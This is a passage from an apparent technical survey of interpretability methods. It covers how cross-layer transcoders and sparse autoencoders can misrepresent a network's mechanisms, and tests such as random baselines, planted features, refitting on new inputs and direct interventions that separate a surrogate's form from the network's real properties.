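A simplified version shows how one step can replace two. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ equals 1 when $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar units cover the other cases where $i=1$, and the sum of all four equals $i$ on every allowed input. The shortcut fails only on inputs that never occur in training, such as $a=1.5$, $b=-1.5$ and $c=d=1$, where the network gives $i=1$ but all four units give 0.

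An analyst who read the circuit from the cross-layer transcoder would conclude that the inputs produce the answer directly. But in the network, only the second-layer neuron writes the answer. Ameisen and colleagues had warned that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might use a different mechanism from the network's. They hoped that making it match every layer's output, not just the final one, would reduce the problem, but the XOR network's transcoder did match every layer's output and still used a different mechanism.

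### Why extra decoders are almost free

The training objective encourages this shortcut. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature with activation $a_j$ adds

$$\lambda\tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_j\rVert\,a_j\big)$$

to the loss, where $W_j$ consists of the feature's output vectors for all the layers it writes to, joined end to end. If each of $N$ such vectors has length 1, the joined vector has length $\sqrt N$. With nine layers, one feature that writes to all of them has a length of 3, whereas nine features that write to one layer each have a total length of 9.

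The tanh function makes the difference larger because it levels off at 1. If a feature with one output vector contributes $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96, to the penalty (leaving out $\lambda$), a second output vector of the same length raises this to $\tanh(2\sqrt2)$, or 0.99. The second vector thus adds 0.03, while a new feature in the later layer would add 0.96. In transcoders that limit the number of active features instead of using a penalty, extra output vectors don't count toward the limit. The software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) uses the same joined length in its penalty, so this incentive is not specific to one team's code.

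Lange and colleagues consider the objection that imitating a deep computation in one step usually takes many more features, which should encourage the transcoder to follow the true steps instead. In the XOR network, the difference depends on the number of input pairs. With two pairs, four units are enough for the shortcut. With ten pairs, the answer is true for 1,024 different inputs, so the same kind of shortcut would need 1,024 units, while the two-step network would need only 21 neurons. A transcoder with a limited dictionary might then learn the real steps more easily. The toy network proves that a transcoder can skip steps, but not that this is common in language models.

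### Evidence from language models

Lange and colleagues looked for signs of skipping in GPT-2 small. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with 10,000 features per layer on the same 100 million tokens. To make the comparison fair, they trained the per-layer transcoders jointly with a single summed loss. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

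They then traced what led Gemma 2 2B to its most likely next token on dozens of prompts. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative contribution grew steadily across layers, but with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2, because different teams made the two kinds of transcoder. Some shift towards early layers is also legitimate. If the network computes a feature in its first layer and merely maintains it afterwards, a cross-layer transcoder correctly attributes it to the first layer.

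A larger experiment had more mixed results. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B with exactly 360 active features per token, which training could distribute freely among the layers. An even split would be ten per layer. The third layer had 13.8, although its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had 0.9. Both results fit the prediction that early features take over work from later layers. But most of layers 10 to 22 had between 12 and 14, and from layer 5 to layer 27 the number of features had a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer was to reconstruct. The concentration in the first layer of GPT-2 is therefore not a general property of cross-layer transcoders. Feature counts are also only indirect evidence, since a layer with many active features could still lack the one that matters for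 a particular step.

The usual quality scores do not detect skipped steps. Zhuo and colleagues report a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that passes only through features, not reconstruction errors. Letting training distribute the features raised this score from 0.58 to 0.62. The transcoder that skipped the second step of the XOR network had no reconstruction errors, so it would have scored a perfect 1. Matching the model's predictions is no better a test. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders predicted the same next token as the original model more often than per-layer transcoders did.

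Their experiments on the model itself are more informative. When they changed a feature's strength, the transcoder's predictions of the effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. Skipped steps could explain this, but so could accumulated reconstruction error.

Lange and colleagues propose a penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's output vectors separately, so that writing to nine layers would count as 9 instead of 3. They also suggest letting a feature write only to the next few layers. In a model with 80 layers, a window of five would reduce the sets of output weights from 3,240 to about 400, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. They had not tested either change, and a feature could still skip a step within its five-layer window.

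Crosscoders can mislead about layers in a different way. *fmxcoders* reports that the output weights of a typical crosscoder feature are spread evenly over the layers, so the feature looks like a concept the layers share, but on average only one or two layers determine when it is active. These features mostly detect surface patterns such as digits, whereas features that do depend on several layers detect concepts such as US states.

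### Two accounts of a software licence

The choice of transcoder can change what an analyst concludes about a whole behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, which grants permission to "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of software. Lange and colleagues asked how the model produces the word "sell" after "and/or".

Per-layer transcoders yielded two groups of features in the late layers. One promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs in that tense. Together they make the model almost certain to predict "sell". Other features respond to the "and/or" construction and the context of a software licence, and direct links from the licence's words may represent memorisation. On this account, the model applies general rules of grammar and adds a correction for the text it has memorised.

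The cross-layer transcoder also had a feature that promotes "sell", but its inputs came mostly from features in the first two layers that either identify particular tokens or are active nearly all the time. The team found no counterpart to the present-tense features. On this account, the model looks up the next word of a memorised text without using grammar.

Further tests showed that the present-tense features are not specific to the licence. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers pushed the model's activations against these features, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention also changed the verb forms for a licence they had invented. The model therefore has directions that control tense, and the cross-layer transcoder did not reveal them.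 But these interventions show that the directions can affect the output, not that the model relies on them when it recites the licence.

Either account could be wrong. The model might use a simple lookup, in which case the cross-layer transcoder would be right and the intermediate step would be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. Per-layer transcoders can produce such artefacts, as Olah's example of a repeated data point showed. The two accounts imply different behaviour on unfamiliar licences, but measuring fidelity cannot show which is correct.

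### The geometry that an encoder assumes

The encoder of an SAE also limits what its features can represent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the common encoders in a way that makes these limits visible. An encoder first computes a list of numbers $v = W^{T}x+b$ from the activation vector $x$. It then replaces $v$ with the nearest point in a set $\mathcal S$ of allowed codes:

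$$z=\arg\min_{\pi\in\mathcal S}\lVert \pi-v\rVert^2$$

This operation is called a projection. For ReLU, $\mathcal S$ contains every list without negative numbers, and the nearest such list to $v$ is $v$ with its negative entries replaced by zero. For TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries, the allowed lists must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU, which sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, combines the ReLU projection with a second projection that turns each feature on or off.

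The set $\mathcal S$ determines the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature is active when a weighted sum of activations exceeds some value, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a network represents cold, warm and hot as three points along a line. Any such region that contains warm but not cold must also contain hot, so no single feature of these SAEs can stand for warm alone. An analyst might train many SAEs of this type and still conclude that the network has no separate representation of warmth.

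| Encoder | Where a feature can be active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| TopK | In wedges that fan out from a point | Those that differ in direction and have equally many dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a reference point | Those that are far apart |

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data. In the first test, the concepts were clusters of points in a plane, and a straight line could separate only some of them from the rest. The researchers measured how well the best feature matched each cluster with an F1 score, which is 1 only if the feature is active on every point of the cluster and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate but never more than 0.5 on one that no line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both.

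The second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK always activates the same number of features, so it explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. The ReLU and JumpReLU encoders could use more features for the more complex clusters, and they reconstructed nearly all of them well.

The team then designed an encoder for concepts with both properties. SpaDE compares the activation vector with a set of learned reference points and projects the results onto the lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1:

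$$z=\mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\lVert x-W_i\rVert^2\big)$$

With $\lambda=1$ and squared distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 3 to three reference points, the corresponding features have strengths of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The strengths always sum to 1, and only features with nearby reference points are active. The number of active features can vary, and a feature's region can surround a cluster. In the first test, SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. It also had the most specific features on DINOv2, a vision model, and those features matched four of ten image classes perfectly.

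These tests show clearly that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can find. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE is the right choice for language models, because the artificial data had the two properties SpaDE was designed for. SpaDE also has its own bias, because its features always mark regions around reference points and so will make any network's concepts look like separate clusters. In the first test, they divided one real cluster in two. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that exclude one another, and they do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE for every purpose.

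### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts vary continuously, and networks often represent them along curves or surfaces, which researchers call concept manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found several in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week form a loop, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the curve.

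A loop that lies in a plane needs only two or three features if their strengths vary smoothly around it. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features reconstructs every point on it. They describe two ways of falling short:

- In *shattering*, different features cover separate pieces of the manifold, such as one feature for each day.
- In *dilution*, many features with overlapping ranges cover it, and no small group is enough.

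They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAE shattered the shapes when it had too few active features, captured them with about four, and diluted them with more. The shapes were the same each time, so an analyst who saw only the features could mistake an effect of the number of active features for a fact about the data.

On Llama, they compared five types of SAE: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. On average, these SAEs used far more features to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold had dimensions, so they diluted the manifolds. For calendar years, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so repeated every ten years, and others that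 responded to the decade. For days of the week, the borders between features had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues had predicted, with wedges for TopK and flat boundaries for L1.

All five types describe activations as sums of single directions, which makes it easy to mistake a loop for a list of unrelated concepts. A good reconstruction still contains the information about the loop, but it is spread over a group of features that the analyst has to identify. Bhalla and colleagues identified such groups by fitting a model of which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude one another. The model recovered the known manifolds for temperature and colour and found a new one for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Comparing the directions of the features did not work, because features that cover different parts of a curve can point in very different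 directions. Bhalla and colleagues call their model a workaround, since features with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

Researchers still disagree about whether curves or directions are more fundamental. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose that networks build their representations from a fixed set of "atomic" directions. They show that a curve can arise merely because certain directions are often active together, and they recovered curves for dates and colours from small sets of features. On this view, finding a curve in the activations does not refute the assumption behind SAEs.

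Their experiments also show that a dictionary's size can make a concept vanish from it. They trained SAEs on embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector, and looked for a feature that responds to words beginning with "a". A dictionary of 512 features had one. In a dictionary of 2,048, the most general such feature responded to every word beginning with "ah" but to only 24% of those beginning with "ab", because narrower features responded to the rest instead. In a dictionary of 131,072, a general feature again responded to 95% of the "ab" words. The gap at the middle size disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active features at once. An analyst with only the medium-sized dictionary might have concluded that the network does not represent the first letter as a separate concept.

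Cross-layer transcoders have similar gaps. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. The features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew.

### Agreement between training seeds

The share of features that recur when the analyst changes the training seed varies widely between studies. It was about 30% in the large dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained. Peng and colleagues found higher rates for smaller dictionaries trained on Google's Gemini Embedding 2, with the same minimum cosine similarity of 0.7:

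| Features in dictionary | Recur with a new seed | Recur with a new limit on active features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% |

These matches compare the directions of features, not when they are active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can use the same directions and reconstruct the activations equally well but activate different features on the same input. Two runs could therefore produce the same list of concepts but detect different ones in a particular text.

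But a feature that fails to recur may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues studied the features in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs that almost never reappeared. These features differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space each time, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. To test whether this could explain the instability, the team built artificial data from 80 independent directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Bhalla and colleagues point out that curved concepts could have the same effect, because a loop can be divided into pieces in many equally good ways. In such cases, the group of features is more informative than any one of them.

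A simple formula shows why more seeds cannot correct an error that every run shares. Suppose that an analyst estimates some quantity $q$, such as the number of steps in a circuit, from a surrogate trained with seed $s$. The estimate is

$$q_s = q + B + \varepsilon_s,$$

where $B$ is the error due to the surrogate's design and $\varepsilon_s$ is the error due to the seed. The difference between two runs is $\varepsilon_s-\varepsilon_t$, which does not contain $B$. If the random errors average to zero, the mean over many runs approaches $q+B$, not $q$. In the case of a cross-layer transcoder, a new seed changes the starting weights but does not make extra output vectors any more expensive. Gerasimov and colleagues even gave all 96 SAEs the same activations in the same order, so their experiment could not detect errors due to the training data either.

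The last column of the table shows part of $B$. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit on active features from 32 to 128 in the smallest dictionary, 389 of its 512 features had a match, compared with 470 when they changed the seed. At least 81 features therefore recurred with the new seed but not with the new limit. These features depended on the limit, which a seed test holds fixed.

Peng and colleagues also varied the training data and the dictionary size, which are harder tests to pass than a change of seed. Between 26% and 59% of features recurred in SAEs trained on different collections of text, and about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger one. For principal components, a standard way to find the main directions in data, the rate across collections was mostly zero and never above 15%. They argue that these results are to be expected if the atomic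 directions exist. They also prove that if a network's representations really are sparse sums of such directions, then under certain conditions no other equally efficient dictionary can describe them exactly. However, all the SAEs were of the TopK type, and the proof assumes the same form of representation as the SAEs, so neither the experiments nor the proof can show that this form is correct.

Choosing the design whose features recur most often can even favour a biased one. Gerasimov and colleagues compared three types of SAE at similar levels of sparsity, counting a feature as stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%:

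| Type of SAE | Active features | Stable | Unstable | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

The L1 penalty gave by far the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. The same penalty made crosscoders label more than 2,000 shared concepts as new in a chat model.

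## Which tests separate the effects of a family's form from the network's properties?

Refitting surrogates with new seeds or more data doesn't change their family's form, so it can't show whether the form is responsible for their agreement. An analyst has to change something else, such as the network, the family or the inputs. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Most of them are better at showing that the form caused the agreement than at ruling that out.

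### Could any surrogate have lacked the property?

The first test needs no computing. The analyst states the property precisely and looks for a member of the family that lacks it. If every member has the property, the family's form forces it and no further test is needed. For example, the form forces additive surrogates to lack interactions and decision trees to have flat regions.

Finding a member of the family without the property only partly rules out the family's form as the cause. Some three-leaf trees have no interactions, yet all the three-leaf trees close to the additive network $x_1+x_2$ had an interaction. A more useful test is whether surrogates of a network without the property would also lack it, which theory can sometimes answer.

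*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for any model class about as flexible as neural networks, any score from a group of attribution methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients is compatible with any behaviour near the input being explained. The methods in this group are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. If the network has no interactions between features, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get on its own.

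An example with one input shows why. One network computes $x$. Another computes $3x$ up to $x=0.5$ and $2-x$ above it. Both output 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so with 0 as the baseline, every complete method gives the input a score of 1 at $x=1$ in both networks. But a small increase in $x$ from there raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. SHAP and integrated gradients would agree on the positive score, but their agreement would not show whether that increase raises or lowers the output.

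Suppose a user relies on such scores to decide whether raising an input raises the output. The theorem implies that the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. This is a worst-case result, so the methods might still do well on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets, but no method did well on images.

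### Fitting the same family to a network that lacks the property

The second test compares the original network with one that is known to lack the property. For interactions in tabular data, a good additive surrogate can serve as the comparison network, because it has no interactions and its outputs are close to the original's. The analyst fits trees to both networks in the same way. If both sets of trees show an interaction, their agreement is not evidence that the original network has one. If only the trees fitted to the original show it, some difference between the networks is responsible. That difference may not be the interaction, so the networks should be as similar as possible in other respects.

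For a language model, a common choice is a network of the same shape with random weights, which has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same for three randomised versions of each model:

- one with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
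- one that was randomised in the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output
- one with the weights the model had before training began

As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

They scored 100 features from each SAE for interpretability. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the text that activated it, and used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages also activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were also often similar.

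The scores differed more for the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues mention two earlier studies, one of a single-layer model and one of chess models, in which SAEs did much better on trained networks. They also found a measure that separated trained from random language models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while most features in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few.

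A random network still has some structure. Words occur unevenly in text, and multiplying their vectors by a random matrix preserves much of that pattern. An SAE feature that responds to one word may therefore accurately describe a random network. The experiment shows that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, but it does not show that the features are absent from the networks or that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. It also doesn't establish whether the similar scores come from the SAE's form, the text or the language model's architecture.

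### Randomising the dictionary instead

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE. With a *frozen decoder*, the features' output directions stay at random values while the encoder learns when each feature activates. With a *frozen encoder*, the input directions stay random, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the outputs. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, training can adjust each output direction, but the direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

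They compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the main metrics, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 compared with 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept, such as the language of a text. Causal editing measures whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

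These headline figures combine the best results of different baselines. No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything, as the results for one type of SAE (BatchTopK with 160 active features) show:

| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
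| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The strongest baseline is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ to any direction at right angles to that starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning, since two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to 0.31, the explained variation fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so those two scores depend rather little on learned directions.

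One reason is that in a dictionary of 73,728 features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing selects the best one. The trained SAEs still did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variation. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5).

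Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general. If a random dictionary scores nearly as well as a trained one, the score is weak evidence that the trained dictionary has found the network's own features. The network may still have such features, and the trained SAE may have found some of them.

### Planting a known truth

A comparison network can reveal false reports of one property. An analyst who builds the whole system can also count what the surrogates miss. Lange's XOR network and Olah's absolute-value function, both discussed in earlier sections, are examples of such systems. In both, the surrogate gave the right outputs by the wrong mechanism.

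Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated artificial activations from about 20 of them at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the planted features, nearly all of them frequent ones, while TopK recovered 43%. An analyst who compared the first three types would find that they mostly lacked the same rare features and might conclude that the network lacked them too.

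The result depends on what the researchers planted. When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, where its random baselines came about as close to its trained version as the other types' baselines came to theirs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. The planted features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a real network. Failing an easy planted example is a reason to doubt a family, but passing doesn't guarantee that the family will work on a real network.

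The same method can test the scores researchers use to judge surrogates. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, many arranged in hierarchies where a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and added four controls: a perfect SAE made from the known features, two with random weights, and one with its output directions shuffled. A sound benchmark should rank all 39 SAEs by how well they match the known features.

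One benchmark, spurious correlation removal, tended to give better SAEs lower scores when it deleted many features. It trains a deliberately biased classifier, deletes the features most associated with the bias and measures how much the classifier improves. On a real language model, the score at these settings fell as training went on. Artificial activations with a planted truth can't be used to check every benchmark, because interpretability scores and causal editing both need real language.

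Chanin also measured how much each score varies when only the benchmark's random seed changes. On one widely used SAE, two interpretability scores had to differ by 0.016 before the difference was reliable, and two probing scores by 0.035. By that standard, the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found on interpretability is probably more than benchmark noise, but their gap of 0.03 on probing might not be. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different SAEs.

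Once an analyst knows the rate of false reports, it can correct other results. In Gosiewska and Biecek's benchmark, 51% of the explanations of random forests contained interactions, but so did 15% of those for a model that had none. Suppose the method makes false reports at the same rate for forests and never misses a real interaction. The true share $s$ then satisfies

$$0.51 = s + 0.15\,(1-s),$$

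which gives about 42%. If the method misses some interactions, the true share is higher.

Planting a property directly in a network's weights is safer than planting it in the training data, because retraining can leave it unclear what the network has learned. This happened when Tan and colleagues altered data on bicycle rentals. However, nobody can set the weights of a large language model by hand.

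### Relaxing the form by one step

The next test changes the family. If additive surrogates all represent a network as having no interactions, the analyst adds terms for pairs of inputs and refits them. For trees, the analyst can allow another leaf, and for sparse surrogates, weaken the penalty or raise the limit on active features. If the fit improves and the consensus disappears, the old form was responsible for the consensus. If the consensus persists in a family that could easily have produced a different result, there is stronger evidence that it reflects the network, but only with respect to the one restriction the analyst relaxed.

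*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding interactions between selected pairs of inputs to additive models trained on data. Selection is necessary because 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs and 1,000 inputs form 499,500. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) fits such models to a trained black box, after querying it to identify interactions that can be left out. *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees* describes a test that compares an unrestricted model with one that cannot represent a particular interaction. If the restricted model predicts clearly worse, the interaction is probably real.

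Before adding any terms, the analyst can examine the remainder, $f(x)-g(x)$. The network's outputs contain no noise, so all of the remainder is the surrogate's error. For the best additive surrogate, the remainder averages zero at every value of each input, because otherwise changing one of the curves would improve the fit. Plots against one input at a time therefore show no trend, and the analyst has to plot the remainder against pairs of inputs.

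Adding pairwise terms to a surrogate may not be enough to reveal interactions. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$, where each input is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Every pair of inputs has an average joint effect of zero, so pairwise terms do not improve the fit, and the best surrogate is still the constant 0. An analyst who looked only at the fitted terms would conclude that there are no interactions, because the only warning would be the fidelity score of zero.

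Surrogates with pairwise terms can also be ambiguous. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out that effects can move between the single-input terms and the interaction terms without changing any prediction. For example, if each input is 0 or 1,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2-\tfrac14+(x_1-\tfrac12)(x_2-\tfrac12).$$

The two sides are equal for every input, but the left looks like a pure interaction and the right looks like two separate effects plus an interaction. Lengerich and colleagues resolve this by counting as interaction only what terms with fewer variables cannot represent. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, the interaction is the last term on the right. But the division between separate effects and interaction changes with the input distribution. If $x_1$ is 1 in 90% of cases, the separate effect of $x_2$ rises from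 0.5 to 0.9, although the network is the same.

### Refitting on other inputs

The analyst can use that dependence on the inputs as a test by refitting the same family on a different distribution of inputs and checking whether the reported property changes.

Suppose the network computes $x^2$ and the surrogate is a straight line, fitted to inputs spread evenly between $a$ and $b$. Write $x=m+u$, where $m$ is the midpoint of the interval, so that

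$$x^2=m^2+2mu+u^2.$$

Because $u$ is symmetric around zero, $u^2$ is uncorrelated with $u$ and does not affect the slope. The best line therefore has slope $2m = a+b$.

| Inputs | Slope of best line | Fidelity ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| $-1$ to 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first interval, every well-fitting line has a slope close to 1, and the high fidelity gives no reason for doubt. On the second, fidelity is even higher, but the slope is 3. The network has no single slope, so the constant effect came from the surrogates' linear form.

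Buja and colleagues generalize this by defining a fitted quantity as well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Their diagnostic refits the regression nine times, each time giving more weight to cases near a different value across one input's range. If the coefficient changes by more than sampling error can explain, it is not well specified.

They tried it on a regression of the number of homeless people in 505 districts of Los Angeles. The ordinary coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was too small to distinguish from zero. The reweighted coefficient was negative in districts where the percentage was low and positive where it was high. The ordinary coefficient had averaged these opposite associations.

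*maars* (2021), a software package for this kind of analysis, distinguishes two uses of reweighting. If an input's coefficient changes when the analyst reweights the cases by that input, its effect is curved. If the coefficient changes when the analyst reweights by another input, the two inputs may interact. With a network, the analyst can generate new cases for the network to label instead of reweighting existing ones.

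A coefficient that stays the same when the data are reweighted is weaker evidence than one that changes. Suppose the network computes $x_1+0.3x_2x_3$, where the inputs are independent and equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. The fitted coefficient of $x_2$ is 0.3 times the average of $x_3$, which is zero. Reweighting by $x_1$ or $x_2$ leaves it at zero, and only reweighting by $x_3$ shows that $x_2$ matters. For $x_1x_2x_3$, the analyst would have to change the distributions of two inputs at once to see that the third matters.

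The new distribution also has to differ enough from the old one. If the inputs to $x^2$ move from the range 1–1.1 to the range 1.05–1.15, the slope of a fitted line only changes from 2.1 to 2.2. *Models as Approximations I* points out that a wrong model is more likely to look right over a narrow range. New data with the same correlations can also lead to the same mistake, as with the sparse surrogate that credited the total of two debts.

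Sparse feature dictionaries are harder to judge this way, because a real feature may disappear when the new text does not contain its concept. The test works better when the analyst suspects something specific in the data. For example, retraining Olah's transcoder without the repeated data point should remove its false feature.

### Testing the network itself

All the tests so far rely on surrogates, but for a narrow question about behaviour, the analyst can run the network instead. Testing whether two inputs interact at particular values takes only the four evaluations in the contrast from the worked example, $f(1,1)-f(1,-1)-f(-1,1)+f(-1,-1)$. The contrast is 4 for $x_1x_2$, whose linear surrogates all miss the interaction. A nonzero contrast proves that the inputs interact, whatever the surrogates show, but a contrast of zero rules out an interaction only at the values tested. For example,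 in $x_1x_2(1+x_3)/2$ a third input switches the interaction on and off, so the contrast is 0 when $x_3=-1$ and 4 when $x_3=1$.

The statistician Giles Hooker developed a test of additive structure that covers the whole range of inputs. It measures the error that results from replacing the network's function with the closest function that leaves out the interaction. When the inputs are independent, this error is a quarter of the average squared contrast:

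$$\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x_1,x_2,r)-f(x_1',x_2,r)-f(x_1,x_2',r)+f(x_1',x_2',r)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r$ stands for all the other inputs, and $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ are values drawn separately from $x_1$ and $x_2$. For $x_1+0.3x_1x_2$, the result is 0.09, or about 8% of the function's variance of 1.09. A score of zero for a pair also rules out every larger interaction that includes both inputs, so the analyst doesn't need to test those.

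Both calculations evaluate the network on combinations of inputs that may never occur. For example, the "feels like" temperature rarely differs much from the actual temperature, so a contrast that changes only one of them will evaluate the network on unusual weather. An interaction that appears only for such inputs is a real property of the network but may not matter to anyone who uses it.

Testing a claim about mechanism requires an intervention inside the network. If the XOR network computed the answer directly from the inputs, as the cross-layer transcoder's circuit did, erasing the intermediate results would not change the answer. Take an input for which the first-layer neurons $e$ and $g$ both equal 1, which makes the answer true. Setting $e$ to zero without changing the inputs reduces the second layer's value from 1 to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+1-1)=0$, so the network no longer outputs true.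 The network therefore uses the intermediate step that the transcoder left out.

A change in the output is convincing evidence that the network uses a feature only if the intervention keeps activations realistic. Pushing activations far outside their usual range can change almost any output, even if the push is along a direction the network doesn't normally use. To test whether Gemma relies on its present-tense features when it recites the MIT licence, one could replace their values with typical values from text where they are inactive and see whether the probability of "sell" falls.

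A lack of change is harder to interpret because networks often have redundant parts. If the output is the larger of two values that are both 1, erasing either one has no effect, but erasing both does. An unchanged output therefore does not prove that the erased part was unused.

### Many inputs and vague properties

Direct tests become expensive when a question involves many inputs at once. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many evaluations it takes to find out whether a network responds to small changes in an input. Suppose the changes go up to $\delta$, the smallest response that counts is $\varepsilon$ and the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of input. Then $n$ random evaluations detect a real response with a probability of at least

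$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

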